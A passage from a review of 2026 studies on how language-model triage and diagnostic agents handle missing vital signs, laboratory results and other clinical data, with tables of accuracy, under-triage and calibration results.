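| Poor blood supply to the heart | Positive result | 2–11% | 11% | 70% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | Negative result | 0.4–2.5% | 2% | 5% |
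| Urinary tract infection | Before the test | 0–1% | 15% | 20% |
| Urinary tract infection | Positive result | 0–8.3% | 90% | 80% |
| Urinary tract infection | Negative result | 0–0.1% | 1% | 5% |

The model's estimates were usually closer to the reference range than the clinicians' were. For pneumonia, however, its initial estimate was too high, and it raised that estimate too much after the positive result. Its answers imply that the result multiplied the odds of disease by about 8, while the midpoints of the reference ranges imply about 2.5.

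In the urinary case, a positive test raised the model's estimate to 90%, when the reference was at most 8.3%. The estimate would have been more accurate without the test result. In practice, a model that made this mistake could recommend antibiotics to someone who did not need them. Five cases are too few to show how common such errors are.

### Hiding one kind of finding

Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, measured the effect of missing information more directly. They took 469 cases from three medical test collections, hid one type of finding at a time, and asked the language model Llama 3.3-70B for a diagnosis. Accuracy fell by:

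- 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results
- 16.6 points without imaging results
- 7.2 points without symptoms
- 7.1 points without the physical examination

Vital signs were not a separate category. Removing laboratory results caused a large drop in performance, but the drop would probably be smaller in an ordinary emergency department. People who write test cases often include a blood result because it points to the answer, whereas many real patients have blood results that do not change the clinical decision.

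Wong and colleagues then tested whether asking questions could make up for the missing findings. Their agent, MedClarify, lists possible diagnoses with probabilities and picks the question it expects to reduce the entropy of that list the most. It treats related diseases as partly the same, so distinguishing two types of pneumonia counts for little.

In one example, a 50-year-old man has had severe lower chest pain for an hour. An agent that chose its questions without MedClarify's calculation asked ten questions and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back and whether he had vomited or drunk alcohol, and correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. In a real emergency department, he would still need an electrocardiogram and a troponin test, because those answers do not rule out a heart attack.

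With laboratory results hidden, MedClarify's questions raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, while the simpler questioning agent gained only 1.7 points. With imaging hidden, the gains were 23.7 and 0.9 points. But the simulated patient answered from the clinical record, so some answers may have revealed findings that a real patient would not know, such as a lactate level.

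Missing data may reduce the performance of specialised models more than that of language models. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that language models were more robust than conventional machine learning when emergency triage data were missing or came from a different setting. This result is only relative, so language models could still miss too many ill patients.

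### ChatGPT Health with and without measurements

More data can improve a model's average accuracy while making its advice worse for some of the sickest patients. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in OpenAI's consumer health service.

Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and another that added vital signs, examination findings and a table of laboratory results. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four recommendations: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

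The researchers ran each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether the message included a remark that might sway the answer. The main test covered 30 scenarios and produced 960 answers. The table shows the results for the 15 scenarios that had a single correct level.

| Correct level | Scenarios | Accuracy without measurements | Accuracy with measurements |
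|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 4.7% (3 of 64) | 65.6% (42 of 64) |
| Doctor within weeks | 4 | 89.1% (57 of 64) | 96.9% (62 of 64) |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 67.5% (54 of 80) | 86.2% (69 of 80) |
| Emergency department | 2 | 53.1% (17 of 32) | 43.8% (14 of 32) |
| All | 15 | 54.6% (131 of 240) | 77.9% (187 of 240) |

The measurements raised overall accuracy by 23 points, but ChatGPT Health did slightly worse on emergencies.

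Most of the improvement came from patients who could stay at home with a viral sore throat, harmless palpitations, blood in the urine after exercise, or bleeding from haemorrhoids. Without measurements, the service told nearly all of them to see a doctor. The study counts this as over-triage because it used the same correct level for a scenario with or without measurements. But advising a visit is sensible when the only information is that someone has blood in their urine. The 4.7% accuracy is therefore low partly because the correct levels assume information that the model was not given.

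The drop in emergencies, from 53.1% to 43.8%, amounts to three answers. It combines opposite changes in the only two scenarios:

| Emergency | Under-triage without measurements | Under-triage with measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

The patient with ketoacidosis was 23, had type 1 diabetes, and complained of thirst, frequent urination and mild nausea. Given only the symptoms and history, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department every time. The fuller version added a heart rate of 104, a respiratory rate of 20 and an oxygen saturation of 98%. It also added a glucose of 320 mg/dL, a slightly acidic blood pH of 7.31 and raised ketones, which together meet the criteria for ketoacidosis. Although this was much stronger evidence of an emergency, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in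 five of the 16 runs.

In one of the five answers, the model wrote that the results fitted early or mild ketoacidosis, so it had recognised the disease but misjudged the urgency. In another, it wrote "Your vital signs and ability to sip fluids are reassuring". Three of the five answers cited vital signs as a good sign, and three mentioned normal kidney function or potassium. Near-normal vital signs are common in ketoacidosis, and the three readings given here would add only one point to a NEWS2 score.

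A plausible explanation is that the model had to allow for severe ketoacidosis without measurements, while the measurements showed a mild case. Even a mild case needs emergency care because it can worsen quickly.

The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. The fuller version of the case included a slightly raised blood carbon dioxide level of 46 mmHg. Fast breathing normally lowers carbon dioxide in an asthma attack, so a raised level can mean that the patient is tiring and may soon be unable to breathe adequately. The result made little difference to ChatGPT Health's decisions. It still missed the emergency in 13 of 16 runs, often noting that the patient could speak in full sentences.

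The researchers added vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results together, so these results don't show how much vital signs alone would help a system without blood tests. The study log lists the underlying model, which the researchers tested on 9–11 January 2026, as a version of GPT-5-mini. This is a small model, and larger and newer models may do better.

The number of answers also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A referee pointed out in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature Medicine* published with the study that changing details such as race and gender had little effect on the answers. The 16 runs of each scenario were therefore closer to repeats of one test than to 16 separate tests.

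During the review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department in all 128 runs of these cases, with and without measurements. It under-triaged 33 of 192 runs (17.2%) across all six emergencies, compared with 51.6% of runs for asthma and ketoacidosis alone.

Measurements also had inconsistent effects on a safety feature, a crisis message that the service can show when someone reports suicidal thoughts. In one such scenario, the message appeared in all 16 runs without measurements and in none with them. In another, it appeared in seven runs without measurements and in all 16 with them. Vital signs and blood results are poor indicators of suicide risk, so they should not have changed whether the message appeared.

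### Repeat tests with other models

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, argue that the test format caused much of the under-triage. The original prompt required a single-letter answer, told the model to use only the information in the message, and discouraged clarifying questions. They tested five larger models on 17 scenarios of their own, using this exam format and messages closer to what a patient might type. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with the patient-style messages.

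The required letter had a large effect in the asthma case, which they ran 25 times in each format:

| Model | Correct when choosing a letter | Correct in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

This is good evidence that a forced choice can make some models look much less safe than they are. It also matters for autonomous software, because a hospital system may use only the letter or number a model outputs and ignore its written advice.

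The five models got Fraile Navarro and colleagues' ketoacidosis case right in all 125 runs. However, the researchers wrote that case with the help of language models and did not have access to ChatGPT Health. On the original ketoacidosis prompts without measurements, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in all 16 variants, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only nine. The researchers did not rerun the original version with measurements, so it remains unclear whether larger models would also treat those results as reassuring.

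The multiple-choice format might partly explain why measurements helped some patients and hurt others. In free text, a model could tell a patient with mild ketoacidosis to get care the same day, which falls between two of the four options. The format cannot be the whole explanation, since the model had to choose a letter in both versions.

The two groups also disagree about how the results apply to real users. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue in their replies to the referees that real messages are less complete than the scenarios, so real error rates are probably higher. Fraile Navarro and colleagues respond that a real user can answer follow-up questions, and that real error rates could be higher or lower. Neither study included real patients, so neither can settle this.

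### Anchoring on the complaint

In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models for anchoring, which means relying too heavily on the first piece of information. They gave the models a triage conversation in stages and had them assign an Emergency Severity Index level at five points. The first four turns contained the patient's main complaint, and vital signs and history came later.

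The researchers scored the answers with quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for agreement no better than chance. An error of four levels counts 16 times as much as an error of one level.

The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when they received a complete emergency record as structured text. They scored lower on conversations based on the same 425 records, and their scores generally stopped improving after the complaint. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored lower at later points than after four turns.

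The researchers then removed the complaint from the conversations. This changed agreement by 0.02 to 0.21 after four turns, and an effect persisted through the rest of the conversation. When they moved the complaint to the end instead, the models returned to their usual performance once they reached it. Removing stretches of the conversation after the complaint made almost no difference.

The models gained almost nothing from the part of the conversation that contained the vital signs, which is a serious problem for a system that relies on them. The models could find the relevant facts in that part. For example, Claude and GPT-5.5 both identified an average of 3.8 warning signs in each level 1 conversation, compared with 1.8 at level 5. But as the four open models read further, the probability they gave to the correct level fell by a factor of roughly two to six (a rise in surprisal of 0.74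 to 1.82 nats).

Asking for step-by-step reasoning, or taking a vote among several answers from the same model, generally did not raise the scores. The six models agreed with one another more than with the correct levels, so a second model is a weak check on the first.

In another experiment, the models could wait for more of the conversation before choosing a level. The best model scored 0.295 on a sample of 50 conversations. Three clinicians, who tended to wait longer, scored between 0.89 and 0.94 on the same sample.

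The clinicians' scores are surprisingly high, given the studies in which nurses chose the correct level only 59% of the time. Language models had generated these conversations from records with a known level and may have included unusually clear clues. If so, real conversations would be harder for clinicians too. Even so, the conversations contained enough information for a far better answer than the models gave. On a second set of 50 conversations, written by two emergency clinicians, the models' answers also did not improve significantly between the complaint and the end.

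Giving an agent the vital signs in a structured record may avoid some of this problem, since all six models did better with that format. A misleading remark can also sway a model within a single message. In the scenarios where Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted two levels, such a remark raised the share of shifted answers from 3.3% to 13.3%, but it had no clear effect when only one level was correct.

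### Labels that change a patient's priority

A patient's history can also include details that make a model's answer worse. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports an experiment by Jarrett and colleagues. Their paper, *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, was published in *npj Digital Medicine*. They used records from two US hospitals to pair patients who looked equally ill on arrival, although only one later deteriorated. Several language models chose which patient in each pair to see first.

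When given neutral clinical information, the models picked the patient who would deteriorate at a rate well above chance. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary. Labeling the patient a frequent emergency visitor switched the models' choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor label worsened the choices of every model in both sets of records.

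Stigmatising descriptions also caused 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harmful changes than neutral descriptions of the same thing. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

The experiment involved 221,556 comparisons, so the main result is unlikely to be due to chance. But the figures are the highest rates observed, and the effect varied a lot between models. The pairs were also deliberately difficult. When two patients look equally ill, a small detail can easily change which one is ranked first, whereas a patient with very low blood pressure would probably stay first whatever the label.

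A system that received only vital signs could not make this mistake, but it would also lack the complaint and medicines that help identify ketoacidosis or a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. Removing the bias by leaving out labels such as "frequent visitor" would lose much less useful information than removing the whole history.

### Systems that can order tests

A model without test results can still recommend the right test. Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview what to do next in 136 difficult published cases. It chose the correct test in 87.5% of them and a helpful one in another 11%. A system that cannot order tests could therefore still tell a nurse or patient which ones are needed.

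Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of physicians, can ask questions and order tests one at a time. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was more accurate than generalist physicians on published cases and records of emergency visits. That comparison does not show how much of MAI-DxO's accuracy depended on the tests.

Experiments by Bao and colleagues show in more detail what each test adds. Their own agent, Decision2Care, gives a probability for every option at each step and does not write out its reasoning. It orders a test when it estimates at least a 50% probability that the test is needed. It uses a specialised model, but a general language model in the same role was about as accurate.

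One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after surgery to remove the gallbladder. From the history alone, Decision2Care gave an 89% probability of gallbladder inflammation, even though the patient no longer had a gallbladder, and a 5% probability of pulmonary embolism, the correct diagnosis. The probability of embolism was 45% after a CT scan of the abdomen and 96% after a CT scan of the chest. Without the scans, the agent might have kept its original diagnosis and the clot might have gone untreated.

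Bao and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, but the agent's accuracy also improved overall across the study's 546 emergency admissions. It would have been correct in 59.3% of cases if it had diagnosed from the history alone, and its final diagnosis after the tests was correct in 86.5%. New evidence changed its leading diagnosis from wrong to right in 22.7% of cases and from right to wrong in 0.7%.

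The researchers also removed one type of evidence at a time from the completed records:

| Evidence removed | Patients who had it | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports | 303 | 24.4 points |
| Ultrasound reports | 146 | 16.4 points |
| Lipase and amylase (blood tests for pancreatitis) | 152 | 9.9 points |
| Routine blood tests, examination or vital signs, each removed separately | Not given | 1.3 points or less |

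Routine blood tests mattered much less here than laboratory results did in Wong and colleagues' cases. Many of these patients had abdominal diseases that show on a scan, and the agent still had the scan when the researchers removed the blood tests. A system with neither scans nor blood tests would probably perform worse than the figures for removing each one separately suggest.

The average also understates the importance of blood tests for pancreatitis. Among 37 patients with pancreatitis who had lipase and amylase results, accuracy fell by 54.1 points when those results were removed, while removing any other single source did not change it. Vital signs added very little to identifying the disease when all the other data were available, but this does not measure how useful they are for judging urgency.

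Decision2Care became more cautious when it had less information. With complete records, it was confident enough to decide about half of the cases itself, and it flagged the rest for a clinician. Without the history, its overall accuracy fell to 59.4%, but it decided only 35.1% of cases itself and was right in 97.5% of those. Replacing decisive results with false normal findings lowered overall accuracy further, to 22.2%, and the agent was right in only 84.3% of the few cases it decided itself.

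Genuine test results occasionally misled the agent. In one set of runs, it was confident but wrong about four patients, and each error followed a single scan report. When the researchers removed that report, the agent correctly diagnosed three of the four patients.

Decision2Care read about half of the available records for 72 patients and predicted death about as well as three intensive care clinicians who had all the records. For each of two patients with bleeding in the brain, one record changed the prediction far more than the rest. A scan report raised one patient's predicted risk of death within 30 days from 55% to 79%, and notes that the other patient was alert and obeying commands lowered the predicted risk from 60% to 8%. None of the eight or nine records that the agent read next, mostly single blood results, changed either prediction by more than five percentage points.

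## How language models treat a missing result

A system that never receives a troponin result can make the mistake of assuming what it would have been. Advice based on an assumed normal troponin can read exactly like advice based on a measured one, so a nurse may not notice that the result was assumed.

### Decisions that a missing result cannot change

Sometimes a decision can be determined without the missing results because no values they could take would change it. Clinical scores add up points and compare the total with a threshold, so arithmetic shows whether the missing results could change the decision. Let S_min be the total if every missing item scores as low as possible, S_max the total if every missing item scores as high as possible, and T the threshold.

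- The patient meets the threshold whatever is missing: S_min ≥ T
- The patient falls short whatever is missing: S_max < T
- The decision is undeterminable: S_min < T ≤ S_max

*Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) gives an example from the HEART score for chest pain. The history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin each score up to two points. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate risk, and 7 or more high risk. If only the troponin is missing and a patient has 2 points from the other items, the total could be anything from 2 to 4, so the risk could be low or moderate. A patient with 0 points from the other items can reach 2 at most and is at low risk whatever the troponin result.

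The table below shows the same arithmetic for all six scores in Vera Zúñiga's study, assuming a clinician has supplied everything except the blood results.

| Score | Use | Missing blood result | Known points that fix the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| qSOFA | Suspected sepsis | None | Any |
| PERC | Ruling out pulmonary embolism | None | Any |
| Wells | Likelihood of pulmonary embolism | None | Any |
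| CURB-65 | Severity of pneumonia | Urea (0–1 point) | 0, 3 or 4 |
| HEART | Chest pain | Troponin (0–2 points) | 0, 1, 4, 7 or 8 |
| Cockcroft–Gault | Kidney function, for drug doses | Creatinine | None |

An agent with less information can settle fewer cases. If both the ECG and the troponin are missing, four points of the HEART score are unknown, and no combination of the other items determines the risk category. PERC rules out a pulmonary embolism only if the patient passes every criterion. A heart rate of 110 is therefore enough to fail it, but normal vital signs alone leave the result undetermined.

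This check shows that the score's answer is certain, but the answer can still be wrong. For example, a negative qSOFA can be fully determinable in a patient with sepsis, since the score misses about half of such patients. The check also treats improbable results the same as likely ones. Strict determinability therefore requires some tests that a doctor following the threshold model would skip because their results would very rarely change the treatment. However, the check doesn't require probability estimates, which language models sometimes make badly.

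### Models that have to answer

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight language models could recognise when the available information was enough to make a decision. A physician wrote 94 cases based on 16 common scoring systems. Some cases were complete, some lacked items that could not change the decision, and the rest lacked items that could. The models had to answer that the patient met the criterion, that the patient did not meet it, or that they could not determine which. Each model was tested only on scoring systems it had already explained correctly, so its errors can't be due to not knowing the rules.

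Accuracy was 93 to 100% with complete information and a plain prompt. The table shows the results when items were missing. The cautious prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and encouraged the model to choose "unable to determine" if unsure.

| Model | Determinable, plain prompt | Determinable, cautious prompt | Undeterminable, plain prompt | Undeterminable, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
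| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
| o3-pro | 97% | 97% | 34% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 86% | 57% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 89% | 32% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 72% | 62% | 69% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 gave a definite answer in nearly 90% of the cases where the facts did not support one. Asking it to reason step by step, without the advice about caution, raised its accuracy on these cases from 11% to 57%.

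The main cause of error was imputation, or filling in a missing value with an assumed one. Watanabe and colleagues classified 125 wrong answers from the step-by-step prompt. In 102 of them (82%), the model had assumed a plausible value and drawn a firm conclusion from it. In another 18, the model based its answer on the fact that the value was missing, either declaring the score impossible to calculate or choosing the more serious answer as a precaution. Having the models review their own answers did not solve the problem.

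Reducing premature answers does not always increase needless abstention, which is a refusal to decide when the known facts are sufficient. Watanabe and colleagues argue that the increase is inevitable. Across all models and prompts, higher accuracy on undeterminable cases did tend to go with lower accuracy on determinable ones (a correlation of −0.45). But compared with the plain prompt, the cautious prompt reduced accuracy on determinable cases in only two of the eight models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. With the cautious prompt, Gemini 3 Pro improved by 24 percentage points on undeterminable cases and still got every determinable case right.

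Each model answered only about 20 to 30 undeterminable cases, so small differences between models mean little. No clinicians took the test. The researchers reasoned that a person could in theory score 100% because the answers follow from logic, but busy clinicians may also assume that an unreported finding is normal.

### Agents that can ask

Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician, tested systems that could ask for a missing item, which the models in ClinDet-Bench could not do. The study used 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, 200 for each of the six scores in the first table. Each input had a 30% chance of being absent from the patient's note, and Zúñiga selected the cases so that the category could not be determined in half of them. A simulated clinician answered questions using the full set of facts, although the troponin was not yet available in 10% of cases.

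In Vera Zúñiga's method, a language model reads the note and marks each input as present, absent or unknown, with an exact quotation as evidence. Ordinary code then calculates the lowest and highest possible scores and requests only the inputs that could change the category. The study compared this "bounds" method with three others: asking about every missing input, treating every missing input as normal, and leaving the whole task to an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5.

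| Measure | Ask about everything | Claude Opus 5.5 agent | Bounds | Missing means normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ideal clinician | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| Questions per case | 1.78 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Answered too early | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| Under-triage | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Accuracy, noisy clinician | 87.0% | 83.5% | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| Answered too early, noisy clinician | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 38.7% |
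| Under-triage, noisy clinician | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 8.4% |

Treating missing findings as normal put about 102 of the 1,200 patients in too low a risk category. Nearly all of these errors must have come from the half of patients whose notes did not give enough information to determine their category, so about one in six of those patients was placed too low. MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of medical calculation, also treats missing findings as normal, so a model can score well on it while making this mistake.

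The agent's results suggest that the earlier ClinDet-Bench findings are too pessimistic for current systems. With an ideal clinician, the Claude Opus 5.5 agent almost never answered before it had enough information, and only 9.5% of its questions were irrelevant to the category. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the agent was a newer model and had a calculator, a list of the inputs for each score, and someone to ask. Still, its success shows that language models can avoid guessing at missing results.

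Bounds calculated in code were not clearly more accurate than the agent. When Vera Zúñiga made the notes messier, with abbreviations, typing errors and text copied from earlier visits, the agent was right in 99.8% of cases. The bounds method was right in 98.6% when it used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to read the notes. The advantages of the bounds method are that it never answers too early, staff can check its reasoning, and it works with a model small enough to run on a laptop.

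The absolute accuracy figures are probably too high. A Claude model wrote the notes, and a small comparison suggested that Claude models were about three percentage points more accurate on these notes than on notes written by another model. The patients and the clinician were also simulated.

### When nobody can supply the answer

The noisy clinician failed to answer 10% of questions, answered another 5% wrongly, and often gave a range instead of an exact number. The agent's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 83.5%. Every method that relied on questions lost 12 to 16 points, mostly because it abstained, which the study counted as an error. When the bounds method answered, it was right about 97% of the time.

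With the noisy clinician, the system that treated missing findings as normal was the most accurate, at 88.0%, because it made few requests and so few went unanswered. A hospital choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the most dangerous system, since this one under-triaged 8.4% of patients, compared with 0.3% for the bounds method.

An agent without access to blood tests faces this difficulty constantly. If a patient has 2 HEART points and nobody can measure troponin, further questions about it will not help. The agent can abstain and leave the decision to someone else, or it can escalate by assigning the highest risk category still possible. In Vera Zúñiga's study, escalation led the bounds methods to over-triage 9.6 to 12.9% of patients when the clinician was noisy. The rate could be much higher for an agent that never sees a troponin result.

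Real records suggest that these cases are common. Only 52% of 584 published case reports contained enough information to determine the category. The share ranged from 90% for PERC, where one failed criterion determines the category, to 13% for HEART. Treating missing findings as normal gave the right category in 69% of the reports overall and 22% of those that used HEART. Case reports are written for other doctors, so triage notes may have different gaps.

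### Knowing what to ask

Claude Opus 5.5 also had an advantage over many agents because someone had told it exactly which inputs mattered. In ordinary triage, an agent has to work that out itself.

Research outside medicine suggests that agents find it harder to get missing facts than to solve a problem once they have them. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tested agents on planning tasks in which a person held some of the relevant facts. For every model, failing to find out those facts hurt performance more than mistakes in solving the problem did. On the easy and medium tasks, the models made almost no mistakes once they had all the facts.

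*EA-Bench* (2026) describes a camping order that depended on whether to count a friend's promise to bring sleeping pads. GPT-5.5 decided not to count the promise and ordered four pads without asking. It did the same task correctly when given complete instructions. A medical agent could similarly assume, without asking, that a patient who has not mentioned a blood thinner is not taking one.

Ambulance conversations are closer to triage. *DoC* (2026) presents a model that decides during such a conversation whether to commit to a diagnosis or wait. To test these decisions, the researchers also had the model name a diagnosis at each of 3,524 points. The forced diagnosis was wrong at 41.2% of them, so waiting would have been better at roughly 1,450 points. DoC waited at only about 500 of those and waited unnecessarily at 104 others, so its main fault was committing too soon.

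Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol were wrong at about 36% of points when forced to give a diagnosis. Even a strong model may have too little information to make a diagnosis early in a conversation, which makes the option to wait more valuable.

### What an unmeasured test means

An agent's designers can leave a missing test out of the prompt, mark it as missing, or tell the model how to interpret its absence. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2026) compared these approaches. Language models received the laboratory results of 500 patients in a coronary care unit and estimated each patient's probability of dying in hospital.

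The researchers tested whether the models would use informative missingness, which is the information contained in doctors' choices about which tests to order. They measured this with log-loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50% for every patient gives 0.69. The table shows results for four sizes of the open Qwen-3 model, with sizes in billions of parameters.

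| Model size | Missing tests left out | Marked "Not measured" | Told to consider what the gaps might mean | Told how the gaps relate to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1.07 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 8 billion | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 14 billion | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 32 billion | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Marking tests as "Not measured" changed the predictions for individual patients but barely improved average performance. Asking the models to work out what the missing results meant made the two largest models perform worse. All four models improved when the prompt explained the pattern of missing results, for example that doctors may omit a test because the patient is stable.

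When the prompt included the explanation, adding 50 example patients with known outcomes cut the smallest model's log-loss from 0.84 to 0.39 but raised the 14-billion-parameter model's from 0.43 to 0.52. With the examples, some models became overconfident that patients with severe results would die, though many of these patients survived.

The instruction that helped most could be dangerous in an agent that never has laboratory results. When a lactate result is missing in a coronary care unit, a doctor could have ordered the test and chose not to. For someone at home with a wearable device, a missing lactate result doesn't indicate whether they are stable, because nobody was there to order the test. Kobayashi and colleagues raise a similar concern about patients who type only part of a blood report into a chatbot. How a model should interpret a missing result depends on why it is missing,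 and the model's designers usually have to supply that reason.

Telling a model which data are missing helps more when the correct answer is "unknown". *AskWearables* (2026) tested a tool that prepares data from wearable devices for agents. Five of its 100 tasks had "unknown" as the only correct answer because days of data were missing or the device had not synced. Across nine models, agents gave that answer in 31 of 45 runs without the tool and 41 of 45 with it, because the tool listed the missing days and the failed sync. One small model improved from none of five to all five. The tool also led agents to answer "unknown" slightly too often on the other tasks, in 11 of 756 runs compared with 2 of 756 without it.

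Designers can also tell the model not to infer from missing information that a symptom is absent or a test is normal, as the prompt does in *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of online consultations. ClinDet-Bench suggests that such an instruction would reduce these inferences but not eliminate them.

### Clues in simulated records

Missing results also cause problems for researchers who test agents on old hospital records. An agent may order a test that the patient never had, and the simulation must still return something. Some simulations return "normal", which invents a finding. Others return "unavailable", which may reveal that the patient's doctors saw no reason to order the test. An agent that orders lipase and gets "unavailable" could take that as a hint that the patient does not have pancreatitis.

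In *ClinVerse*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by estimating the missing results. Their simulated hospital draws on 150,000 cases, and a model called ClinLab supplies a plausible value for any test the record lacks. When they switched ClinLab off and returned an empty result instead, the share of diagnoses in the right broad category rose from 35.6% to 39.2%. Accuracy for more specific diagnoses hardly changed (31.7% and 31.9%).

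Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent may have used the empty results as clues. If so, its score would overstate how well it could diagnose a new patient for whom nobody has yet considered tests. But they did not test this explanation directly. Chance could also explain much of the difference, because a single agent's accuracy in their main experiments typically varied by two or three points between runs.

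Poor estimates are another possible explanation. ClinLab identified 77% of abnormal results and reported the rest as normal, which could have misled the agent. But accuracy did not fall when the researchers replaced 10 or 20% of the real results with ClinLab's estimates. However, ClinLab's training data included patients' diagnoses, so its estimates may contain clues to them.

### Leaving cases to a clinician

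An agent that cannot obtain a result could decide the cases where its confidence is high and hand off the rest. This approach suits decision models, which *Decision Models* (2026) defines as models that return an answer a program can use directly, such as a choice from a fixed list, instead of free text. If the model also gives a probability for its answer, a hospital can set the minimum probability at which the software acts alone.

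Decision2Care, the diagnostic agent from Bao and colleagues, decided 269 of 546 emergency cases itself when it needed a confidence of at least 70%, and it made four errors (1.5%). Raising the minimum to 80% reduced this to 148 cases and one error. Avoiding every error would have required a cut-off that left it only 69 cases, about one in eight, and nobody could have known that cut-off in advance. These decisions also followed a work-up with blood tests and scans, so the results do not show how many patients an agent could safely decide about from vital signs.

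The method fails if the model is confident when it is wrong. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026) found that accepting only answers with a probability of at least 90% kept about two-thirds of them, with an accuracy of over 97%. But when one of the models, Tev1, judged whether a tumour had invaded bone, it was right only half the time, with an average probability of 85%. The high overall accuracy hid this error, just as a high overall AUROC can hide a disease that a model cannot detect.

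The same stated confidence can also correspond to different accuracy in different tasks. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), the decision model Jev was overconfident on diagnostic cases, and its accepted answers were less accurate on those cases than on examination questions. GPT-6 Sol did better. Every answer it rated at least 90% likely to be correct was correct, but those answers covered only 44% of the diagnostic cases, compared with nearly all of the examination questions. There were only 52 diagnostic cases, so a perfect record on fewer than half of them does not rule out a substantial error rate.

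A probability for each answer may not show that information is missing. In *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage*, You, Zhou and Tang (2026) gave the model Jev four possible actions, including asking for clarification. By one measure, Jev's probabilities were the most accurate of the five models they tested, but it chose clarification at only 3 of the 37 points where the case required it.

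When You and colleagues asked separately whether the information was sufficient, Jev flagged 36 of the 37 gaps. It also reported a gap at 54 of the other 98 points, so only 40% of its warnings were correct. If the patient can supply the missing information, a false warning leads to one unnecessary question. If the missing item is a blood test that the system cannot order, each warning leads to a referral, and Jev would have made a referral at two-thirds of these points.

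## Agents built to work from vital signs

Two groups have built complete systems that turn streams of measurements into triage decisions. Gabrielli and colleagues built Vivaldi, which analyzes hospital monitor readings from emergency patients. Sentinel, which Kim, Kung and colleagues describe in *From Days to Minutes* (2026), triages readings that people with chronic illnesses take at home. Both systems receive other data besides vital signs, but neither can order a blood test.

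### How Vivaldi works

Vivaldi divides the work among five agents, each with its own instructions:

- The triage agent runs fixed code to calculate the shock index, mean arterial pressure and qSOFA. It then uses a language model to adjust the warning limits to the patient's history, for example by raising them for someone with long-standing high blood pressure.
- The doctor agent proposes diagnoses, gives an ESI level and requests calculations.
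- The consultant agent criticises the assessment and suggests other diagnoses.
- The coder agent writes Python code for the calculations and draws graphs.
- The synthesizer agent writes the final note.

The synthesizer must keep the doctor agent's ESI level unless it finds an obvious error, so the triage decision is mostly the doctor agent's.

Some of the adjustments could hide a warning sign. If a patient's temperature averages only 35.5 to 36.0°C, the triage agent should consider that staff may have measured it in the armpit, and lower the threshold for fever. That is often sensible, but an agent that attributes repeated low readings to the measurement site could miss a severe infection that is causing them.

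### One patient through three rounds

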